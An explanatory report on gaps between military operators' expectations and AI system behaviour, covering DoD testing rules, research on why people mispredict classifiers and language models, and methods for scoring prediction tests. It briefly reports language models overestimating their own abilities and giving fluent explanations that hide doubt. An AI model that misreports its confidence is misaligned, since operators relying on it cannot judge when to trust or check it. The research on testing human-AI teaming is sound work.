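# Gaps between warfighters' mental models and AI system behaviour: how testing finds them and how to choose between training and design fixes

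## What is a mental model gap, and what are testers asked to do about it?

A mental model is what a person knows or believes about how a system works. People use it to infer what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. Military operators form mental models of the AI-enabled systems they work with, and some of those models are wrong. A mental model gap is a difference between what the operator expects the system to do in a given situation and what it does. Since April 2024, the US Defense Department has advised its testers to identify the gaps critical to performance or safety and determine whether training or a design change should close them.

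The advice comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI. CDAO (2024) announced a set of frameworks for testing AI, covering the AI model by itself, human systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. Human systems integration means designing and testing a system so that people can use it effectively and safely. The human systems integration framework includes a short example of a gap.

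### The school bus

In the example, a classifier labels the objects in a video feed and always returns its best guess. The operator believes it can return "I don't know", so reads every label as an identification. The example ends with authorised fires on a school bus.

A typical classifier scores each label on a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score. If three labels score 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, it outputs the first, just as it would if they scored 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The operator cannot tell these cases apart unless the screen shows the scores. An object that fits none of the labels still gets one. Some classifiers withhold the label when the top score is too low, so the operator's belief is reasonable, but it is false for this system.

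In the example, the classifier works as its engineers built it, and the operator reasons sensibly from a false premise. Testing the classifier alone would measure its accuracy but would not address the operator's belief. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) criticise defence testing in general for concentrating on the performance and reliability of the technology and neglecting how it fits together with its operators.

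The operator lacks boundary awareness, meaning knowledge of the conditions in which the system works well, those in which it works badly, and those in which nobody has tested it. An operator who had it would put very little trust in a label on an unfamiliar or half-hidden vehicle.

### Situational awareness, trust and reliance

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, such as which vehicles are on the road, where they are heading and who is in them. The operator in the example has poor situational awareness because their mental model of the classifier is wrong. A second camera might reveal the bus in time and correct the operator's understanding of the scene, but the operator would still misread the next label. Someone who knows exactly how the classifier works can also have poor situational awareness if they miss the bus while looking at another screen.

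Trust is a belief about whether the system will do its job. It is less specific than a mental model, so an operator who thinks poorly of the classifier overall may still assume that it withholds a label when the picture is unclear. That assumption could make the operator more willing to act on the labels that do appear. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the situation at hand, which probably requires some boundary awareness.

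Reliance is the operator's actual use of the system's output or action, such as authorising fires based on a label. Testers can observe reliance directly, but they can't infer what operators believe from it alone, because people also rely on systems they doubt when they are short of time or have nothing else to go on. An operator who accepts a label in a test may have misunderstood the classifier, or may have understood it and taken a chance, so testers need other methods to measure what operators expect the system to do.

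### Why a wrong model can be good enough

A mental model has to give useful predictions, but it doesn't have to describe correctly how the system works, just as drivers can stop safely without knowing how brakes work. An operator might wrongly believe that a modern neural network classifier compares each frame with stored photographs, and still predict correctly that it will do badly in fog. By the definition above, there is no gap in that situation, because the system does what the operator expects. An engineer who can describe every layer of the network may be no better than anyone else at predicting how it will behave at dusk.

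So testers should care more about what happens when an operator's prediction fails than about whether the operator's picture of the machinery is accurate. If the same classifier sorts archive footage, the operator's false belief leads to a few minutes of rechecking, but if it feeds a targeting decision, the belief can get people killed. A gap is performance-critical if it can make the mission fail or fall materially short. It is safety-critical if it can lead to death, serious injury or major damage, including harm to friendly forces and civilians. Deciding exactly where to draw these lines is harder than the definitions suggest.

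Gaps can also make operators trust a system too little. An operator who expects the classifier to fail at night, even though it works well then, will discard good identifications. This can cause a mission to fail, but no accident report will record it.

### The instruction on page 44

Defence testing has two main phases. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. In operational testing, representative operators carry out realistic missions with the system so that testers can judge whether it is fit for use. These operators have the skill, training and experience of the people who will use it in the field. The test and evaluation strategy (for some programmes, the test and evaluation master plan) sets out what testers will measure in both phases and how.

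When a gap is found affects what can be done about it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, describes early testing of human systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. A later Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) presents good developmental testing as preparation for success in operational testing. If representative operators first use the classifier in operational testing, the gap appears when the design is already expensive to change.

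The CDAO's framework assumes that no warfighter can fully predict what a system will do (p. 44). Every fielded system will therefore have some gaps, and a test team could never eliminate them all. Under the framework, testers must identify only the gaps that are critical to performance or safety and determine whether training or design should address them.

A training remedy changes what the operator expects, through instruction, practice, documentation or procedures. A design remedy changes the system's behaviour, interface, limits or division of work with the operator. For the school bus, the training remedy might be a briefing that teaches operators that every label is a best guess, and the design remedy might be a threshold below which the screen shows "unknown". Commanders can also impose an operational restriction, a rule that bars or limits use of the system in stated conditions, often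 while engineers prepare a lasting fix. For example, they could forbid the use of labels for targeting on civilian roads. After any of these, testers have to check again because part of the gap, called the residual gap, may remain.

The framework does not define "critical" or give criteria for choosing between training and design fixes. Two test teams could both follow the guidance and find the school bus gap, yet one could recommend a briefing and the other a new software release. Without criteria, teams probably favour training, if only because a briefing is cheaper to add late in a programme. That is a poor reason to prefer it, and the choice should rest on evidence about what each remedy achieves.

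The CDAO's framework is also not binding, so a programme could ignore page 44 without breaking any rule. According to webinar slides by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers are to do, while guidebooks and companion guides explain how to do it. The framework belongs to the second group.

### The binding manual

Eight months after the framework, the department issued rules that cover some of the same ground. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), effective December 9, 2024, governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It binds the military's operational test agencies, and paragraph 3.3.a(3) contains a list of things they must evaluate under the heading of human-machine integration. Four of them bear directly on mental models:

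- **Item (d)** is the degree to which the user can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, including when the system leaves the envelope of expected performance.
- **Item (e)** is the existence of confidence between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions.
- **Item (f)** is the user's ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it in time to prevent unintended outcomes.
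- **Item (g)** is the quality of the instructions and resources that users receive to operate, maintain and support the system.

Item (d) comes very close to requiring testers to measure mental model gaps, and its closing clause also covers boundary awareness. The operator in the school bus example would fail item (d) if a tester asked what the classifier returns for an object it cannot identify. Item (f) covers whether the operator notices when prediction has failed. The school bus is a hard case for this item because a wrong label looks just like a right one. A handbook that left out the fact that the classifier always guesses would fail item (g).

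Item (e) is less helpful because operators can be confident without good reason, as the one in the example was. A test team that counted high confidence as a good result would have scored the gap as a strength. The second half of the item, on interpreting decisions, offers some protection against this mistake.

Other paragraphs of the Department of Defense manual support the same work. The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, as well as model cards, which are short documents on a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected parameters, and test organisations must document unexpected outcomes. The manual also provides for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators "to inform system development", which is about as close as it comes to linking findings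 about people to changes in the machine. Testers must therefore look for gaps, but the manual sets no pass mark for item (d) and no procedure for deciding what to do when users predict badly, so the choice of remedy remains a matter of advice.

The manual's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a video classifier normally does. It is slightly inconsistent about this, because it also says test plans should account for hallucinations, which it defines as a fault of generated content. But the exclusion is explicit, and by 2026 it covers a great deal of the AI the military uses. *AI and the Risks of Tearing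 Down an Old System*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through a targeting and command platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The parent policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), still applies to the department's systems in general, but items (d) to (g) do not apply to language models.

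The department has not reissued the manual to fill this hole. The official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 text in July 2026, with no change recorded. (The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025, although a formal change of name requires an act of Congress.)

### The directive on weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is an older and higher-ranking rule that applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's list of directives, shows changes to other directives as late as June 2026 but none to this one.

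The directive sets three requirements for the interface so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. It must also provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A separate clause requires technologies that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Paul Scharre, in annotations for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this clause was new in the 2023 version and connects it with deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain.

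The services must establish training, doctrine, tactics and procedures for each system, alongside realistic developmental and operational testing. Together, these measures are meant to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The under secretary for personnel and readiness sets the policy for individual and unit training.

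The Department of Defense directive requires both remedies and does not rank them. Its phrase "readily understandable to trained operators" makes them hard to separate. If operators misread a display, the programme office can blame the training, the trainers can blame the display, and both can cite that phrase. The school bus classifier might well comply with the directive without correcting an operator's mistaken belief about what a label means. Its screen could make plain that the operator authorises fires and the software only labels, it could report that the software is running normally, and it could have a clear off switch.

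The directive might not cover the classifier, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The same software would probably be covered on an armed drone but not on a surveillance aircraft, even though footage from either could lead to the same strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

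### Who does the work after the changes of 2025 and 2026

These texts have stayed the same, but the offices behind them have changed a good deal. The largest change is at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual and independently assesses for the Pentagon whether new weapons work. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions. The list of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing and the department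 had cancelled others.

This matters for mental model gaps because the director approves any departure from the manual for systems on that list, while programmes off the list are tested without that outside check. The remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more programmes, often in fields they do not know well. GAO warned that systems could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no case of this. The only field where staff reported a specific lack of expertise was electronic warfare, so any effect on the search for mental model gaps is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because testing people's expectations takes time and specialists and looks easy to drop.

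The CDAO, which wrote the framework, has moved and changed its name. In August 2025 the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, after what MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* describes as a wave of departures among senior leaders and technical staff. In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes continue. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new term doesn't change existing rules. It also reports that the office's website now names only two of its officials, so a test team with a question about page 44 would have trouble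 finding out whom to ask.

The office is short of staff for this work. The unit for responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials expect to fill no vacancies during the reorganisation, according to *GAO*, UA.News' summary of the same audit.

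Most of the work therefore falls to the services' own operational test agencies and to programme managers, who are under pressure to go faster. The Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy allows a Barrier Removal Board to waive non-statutory testing requirements, and the department is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. In a speech covered in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers to "blow up". The team with the waiver power is in the research and engineering office, which also oversees developmental testing and now houses the CDAO's successor.

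There is a case for moving quickly. The War on the Rocks analysis, which criticises the 30-day rule, accepts that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But it argues that this kind of speed is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it. Thirty days is also very little time to recruit representative operators, find out what they expect and compare that with what the model does. By the time a team had finished, a newer model might have replaced the one it tested.

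The department is preparing to rely more on operators' predictions of what AI systems will do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But someone monitoring a system can intervene in time only if they know roughly what it should do next, whereas under the present arrangement nothing happens until a person acts.

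The board appears able to waive items (d) to (g) because they are department policy, but it could not waive a requirement in statute. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4697* (2026), a bill to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

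## Why do operators mispredict AI systems?

The operator in the school bus example didn't know that the classifier always guesses, but could have learned this in a briefing. Operators also mispredict systems that have been properly explained to them, because they reason about software in ways that work well for people and simpler machines. Most of the experiments described here used airline pilots or paid online volunteers, so the results may not fully apply to soldiers.

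### People and classifiers use different features

A person recognises a school bus from its colour, the children around it and the time of day. A classifier does not understand the scene in this way, and learns during training to rely on whatever image properties separate one label from another. For vehicles, the CDAO's framework gives size, number of wheels and protrusions as examples.

An image classifier could label a school bus a missile launcher with a high score, although no operator looking at the same picture would think the two easy to confuse. This could happen if most of the long, many-wheeled vehicles in the training images were missile launchers, and something stuck out from most of them. A school bus is also long, often has six wheels, and has a stop sign that swings out from its side.

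Operators tend to expect a classifier to fail on the pictures that they find difficult themselves. They may then trust its labels on vehicles that look obvious, and doubt its labels on blurred pictures where the outline and wheels are still clear enough for the software.

Operators can mispredict an AI system when they and the system have different information about the same case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this a representation mismatch. In their medical example, a doctor knows whether a patient takes their medicine, which the records leave out, while the software has the latest test results. Two cases that differ for the software can therefore look identical to the person. If the software succeeds on one and fails on the other, its errors may seem random to the person even when they follow a strict rule.

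### Success on one task suggests success on another

Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, so people reasonably infer the second skill from the first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They use "human generalization function" to mean how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

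In their survey, each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law to logical puzzles. Participants kept their original estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers used an algorithm to look for pairs that led to revisions.

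They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that, given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it had an 81% chance of ranking them in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

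Consistent habits can still mislead people, as Vafa and colleagues show with two imaginary models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. Users of model 1 work out its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of model 2 conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, it is wrong a third of the time, even though it can do everything model 1 can and more.

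The general formula for performance in use is Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)), where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of use people give to that question after forming a view of the model. An ordinary benchmark fixes those shares in advance, so it can't measure the harm done when people use the model for questions it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, with the answers that eight language models gave. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.569. They then raised the penalty for trusting a wrong answer, to represent users who rely on a model only when 99% sure of it. Under this penalty, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at 0.392.

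This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more. The gap between the first and last models is tiny, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates for random pairs of questions, most of which would not have changed a real person's beliefs. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong. It implies that people would think a wrong answer had roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced it, so overconfidence looks like a problem with all eight models.

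People who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track players swapping positions in a football team became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed. The model also worked out an economic quantity and then got basic arithmetic wrong. Similarly, a staff officer who has watched a language model summarise a long intelligence report might trust it to add up the vehicles mentioned in the report.

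These models are all now several generations old, but work from 2026 describes the same unevenness. For example, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

 

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, and that accuracy can fall when a model reasons for longer. An operator who assumes that the newest model or the longest reasoning gives the safest answer will sometimes be wrong.

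*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that people mispredict AI because they base their expectations on the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring and correcting one's own work, and current AI models lack some of these. If that is right, people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another will stay unreliable even as scores rise. Beliefs could improve with experience, though, and Vafa and colleagues suggest repeating their survey over time to find out whether they do.

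### Irregular errors are hard to learn

Operators could in principle correct all these expectations by watching a system succeed and fail. How well this works depends on the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues measured how quickly people learn an error boundary.

Participants played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed, which earned and cost them nothing. Accepting therefore made sense only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could not work out which objects were defective, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

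Marvin, the AI system in the game, failed on every small circle. One player first learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and then made a mistake on another red one. The player took about 45 rounds to handle all small circles correctly, even though each object had only three visible features.

The researchers varied how simple the rule for Marvin's failures was. Players earned more when Marvin failed only on red squares, for example, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. They also generally did worse as the number of visible features rose.

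Consistency mattered at least as much. In some versions, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on any others, and the share of players making the best choice still climbed towards 100%. In another version, it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average, so a player who rejected everything lost little. The experiment probably overstates people's ability to learn, because the researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and discarded the worst-performing quarter to remove spam.

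Military operators will often have a harder time learning when a system errs than these players, who found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. An operator who authorises fires based on a classifier's label may never learn what the vehicle was. Real classifiers also tend to fail often in some conditions and occasionally in all the others, the pattern the players could not learn. A software update can move the error boundary after an operator has learned it.

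Evidence on this point is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI error. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) treats it as an open question whether language models' errors follow learnable patterns, and reasons that teaching people noisy patterns is unlikely to help.

### Fluent text hides doubt

An operator who cannot learn the error boundary might still judge each answer by how sure the system seems. With a language model, the operator usually has to infer this from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the text is a reliable basis for that judgement in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

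The researchers first extracted each model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". They then showed participants the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions.

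The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o. People reading the models' explanations did only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The length of an explanation alone made this worse. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did respond sensibly when the text expressed doubt, so much of the problem came from how the models normally write.

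The questions were unusually hard for the models, which answered between 50% and 63% correctly, so the study probably overstates how much people overrate AI in everyday use. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge. An intelligence analyst reading about a familiar region would be better able to check the text, though less so when tired or rushed.

Operators cannot always rely on a model's own estimate of whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks and stayed overconfident as they worked through tasks with several steps. Newer models were not consistently better at judging their own ability. In one experiment, Claude models' estimates improved with general capability, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. A screen that displayed such estimates would give operators more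 information, but some of it would be wrong.

The school bus classifier's one-word labels hide doubt in the same way.

### Hidden modes

Some systems follow clear rules but still surprise people because the rules change with the system's mode, the state that determines what a control does or what a display means. Mode confusion occurs when someone believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. Much of the early evidence came from airline cockpits, after computers took over a large part of the flying.

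Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator for an hour. Fourteen of them averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with the aircraft's automated cockpit. The researchers included unusual events in the flight and asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

Before take-off, researchers asked each of 20 pilots how to abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it to stop the throttles from advancing again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

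Later the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display, because the main sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared. The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might need to do at once to avoid a collision. Seven pilots could not name any method, and only three could name them all.

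A few pilots could describe the autothrottle's behaviour correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others had not realised that they lacked the knowledge, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots got by in normal flying with a few familiar methods, so they rarely discovered what they had misunderstood.

The 1990 crash at Bangalore shows how a mode can change without the pilot intending it. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. This would have been routine at any other time, but here it put the aircraft into open descent mode, in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored altitude limits already programmed. The crew discovered the mode change 10 seconds before impact.

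In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call it an automation surprise when automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They found that the risk is greatest when a system acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, and by then they could have too little time to recover.

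Those conditions could easily arise in military AI. A drone that loses sight of the vehicle it is following might start searching for a new one, or a planning tool might switch to older data when a network link fails. Misunderstood automation also contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

### Plans and predictions about an enemy

The experiments on classifiers and language models all used questions with correct answers, such as trivia questions or whether one of Marvin's objects was defective. But US Central Command uses Claude to prioritise targets, and two competent officers could rank the same targets differently.

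A mental model gap can exist even where there is no right answer. If a commander expects a planning tool to leave enough fuel for the return journey and it does not, testers can confirm the gap by reading the plan. Judging whether the commander relied on the plan too much is much harder. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of judgement. Commanders also learn less from experience in such cases, because they never see how the alternative to the plan they followed would have gone.

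Operators probably carry over to AI systems the habit of inferring one skill from another. If a model convincingly explains an enemy's last three moves, they may believe it can predict the fourth. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives reason to doubt that inference. In one part of the study, people forecast advances in AI research better than GPT-4o did from the same evidence. GPT-4o is an old model, so this is poor evidence about whether people would still forecast better, but the fact that reasoning well does not guarantee forecasting well is relevant to any model that predicts events.

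Operators may also mistake consistency for accuracy. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would complete steps in a problem. Its predictions agreed closely from run to run, with correlations of about 0.77, but they overestimated the learners' chances by 0.33 on average and had almost no relation to who succeeded. Giving the model more context raised the overestimate to 0.47. An officer who ran a prediction about an enemy five times and got the same answer could easily take the repetition as confirmation that the answer was right. The analogy is loose because learners are not trying to deceive anyone, but an enemy who is trying to deceive should be harder to predict.

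Fluent writing is likely to be a bigger problem for plans than for trivia. Plans are long, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises people's confidence. They could also compare that confidence with a single probability for each answer, but there is no obvious way to give a ten-page plan a single probability.

### Will better models shrink the gaps?

AI systems are improving quickly, and a system that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to surprise its operators. Bansal and colleagues' game offers some support for this. Players' scores rose when the researchers added a condition to the rule for Marvin's failures, so that Marvin failed on fewer objects.

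Rare errors are harder to learn from. An operator will see about ten failures in 100 labels if the classifier is wrong one time in ten, but will need about 10,000 labels to see that many if it is wrong one time in 1,000. A long run of correct labels also gives operators a good reason to stop checking. The experienced pilots Sarter and Woods studied had flown hundreds of hours without discovering the gaps in their knowledge of the autothrottle.

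Whether an upgrade reduces overall harm depends on how much more often operators miss the remaining errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of vehicles and a wary operator misses 30% of those errors, so 3% of all labels are uncaught mistakes. If an upgrade halves the error rate but the operator relaxes and misses 90% of errors, uncaught mistakes rise to 4.5% of labels. If the upgrade instead cuts the error rate to 1%, they fall to 0.9%, even though the operator still misses 90% of errors. A large improvement can therefore outweigh complacency when a smaller one does not, although each remaining error will surprise the operator more.

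This arithmetic assumes that errors occur by chance. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes neural networks that were almost perfect on ordinary inputs but failed on sequences the researchers had constructed, where their predicted probabilities could be off by about 25 percentage points. An enemy who found inputs like these would use them on purpose, so an error that was rare in testing could become common in combat.

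## How can testers measure what operators expect?

The habits of thought described above make some mistakes likely, but a test team still has to find out what its own operators believe about the system. The most direct way is a prediction test. Testers show an operator a situation, stop before the system acts, and ask what the system will do and how sure the operator is. They then measure the mental model gap by comparing the answer with what the system does. Interviews, quizzes, surveys and records of behaviour mostly help to explain the result.

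### Running a prediction test

A team testing the school bus classifier might choose 20 video clips, some that the classifier labels correctly and some that it gets wrong. An operator who just names the vehicle on the screen will match the classifier whenever it is right, so the team needs some errors to test whether the operator can predict its output. Operators should not know how many errors to expect. Finding the clips most likely to expose a gap is harder than running the test.

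Each clip plays on the display that operators will use in the field and stops just before the label appears. The tester asks, "What will the screen show next?" An open question works better than a list of options. The classifier can't return "unknown", and a list would either mislead operators about that or reveal it. The operator then says how likely the prediction is to be right and gives a short reason.

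The experiment in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) followed a similar pattern. Participants saw four examples that an AI had classified as forged and four it had classified as authentic, but were not shown its decisions. They predicted each decision, rated their confidence from 0 to 6 and explained the prediction in writing. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to find out whether people understand an AI system, Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting both the confidence rating and the reason.

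Asking operators to give reasons for their predictions can show when a correct prediction was a lucky guess. For example, if a classifier mislabels a bus as a missile launcher, an operator who also mistakes the bus for a missile launcher will predict the label correctly. Testers who looked only at the score would count this as a good understanding of the classifier.

Testers should hold back the classifier's labels until the end. Feedback after every clip would train operators during the test, as it trained the players in Bansal and colleagues' game. A second round with feedback can then measure how quickly operators learn.

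Language models and some other systems often respond differently to the same input, so a single run is a poor standard for judging operators' predictions. The team can run the system 20 times on each situation and ask operators how often they expect a particular result. It should also record the software version, because an update can change the right answers.

Prediction tests also work for planning tools if the questions are about things testers can check, such as the fuel left for the return journey.

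### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of correct predictions, but it can hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose 24 operators each predict whether the classifier will succeed in 20 situations, which gives 480 answers. The classifier succeeds in 15 situations and fails in five. The results might look like this:

| | Operator expected success | Operator expected failure |
|---|---|---|
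| Classifier succeeded (360 answers) | 324 | 36 |
| Classifier failed (120 answers) | 72 | 48 |

The operators were right 372 times, or 77.5% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier's limits and always expected success would have scored almost as well, at 75%.

Testers learn more from two separate rates than from a single score. These operators expected the classifier to succeed in 60% of the cases where it failed, and to fail in 10% of the cases where it succeeded. The first mistake can lead them to act on wrong labels, and the second can lead them to discard correct ones. A single score gives both mistakes equal weight, although they are rarely equally harmful.

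The team should also break the results down by condition, such as clear daylight, fog and half-hidden vehicles. If nearly all of the 72 dangerous mistakes involved half-hidden vehicles, the team would know where the operators lacked boundary awareness.

The Brier score reflects how sure the operators were. For each answer, testers take the probability the operator gave to success, subtract 1 if the system succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If the classifier gets a label wrong, an operator who gave it a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81, one who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 10% scores 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore raise the score the most, which is useful because a confident operator has little reason to check the system.

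A good Brier score can be misleading when failures are rare. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, an operator who says "95%" for every picture will average about 0.05, even if they can't tell easy pictures from hard ones. Testers should compare each operator with someone who always states the average success rate. In the example above, that person would score about 0.19, and only an operator who scored lower would have shown any boundary awareness.

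### When there are many possible answers

Unlike a classifier, which either gets a label right or doesn't, a planning tool might choose among thousands of routes, so hardly anyone will predict the exact one. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, encountered this problem with a board of only 36 squares.

Their 86 participants watched an AI play a four-in-a-row game and then predicted four of its moves. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Because nearly everyone got the first three wrong and the last one right, the researchers could not find a significant difference between people who had seen different explanations of the AI's play.

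The researchers then tried giving partial credit. The AI gave each square a value and took the square with the highest value. "Loss in value" is the value of the square it took minus the value of the square the participant predicted. "Loss in rank" is how far down the AI's ranking the predicted square came, so predicting its second choice is penalised much less than predicting its thirteenth. When the researchers turned the ranks into grades, the second and third questions went from too hard to too easy, and only the first question separated the groups. Partial credit helped somewhat, but four questions were too few, and a pilot run might have caught the questions that nearly everyone got right or wrong.

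Partial credit can also hide serious mistakes in a military test. A route planner might give almost the same value to two routes, one of which passes within range of enemy air defences. If the planner chose that route and an operator expected the safe one, the operator would lose almost no credit on either of Koujalgi and colleagues' measures, even though the mistake could be fatal. Testers would often do better to ask about the difference that matters, for example "Will the route stay out of range of the air defences?"

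### Testing knowledge

In a knowledge test, operators answer general questions about the system, such as "What does the classifier return when an object fits none of its labels?" This question would have exposed the false belief in the school bus example. Such tests take little effort, and testers can give one to every operator before a mission. They also help testers find gaps in the handbook, because if most operators get a question wrong, the handbook may not cover it.

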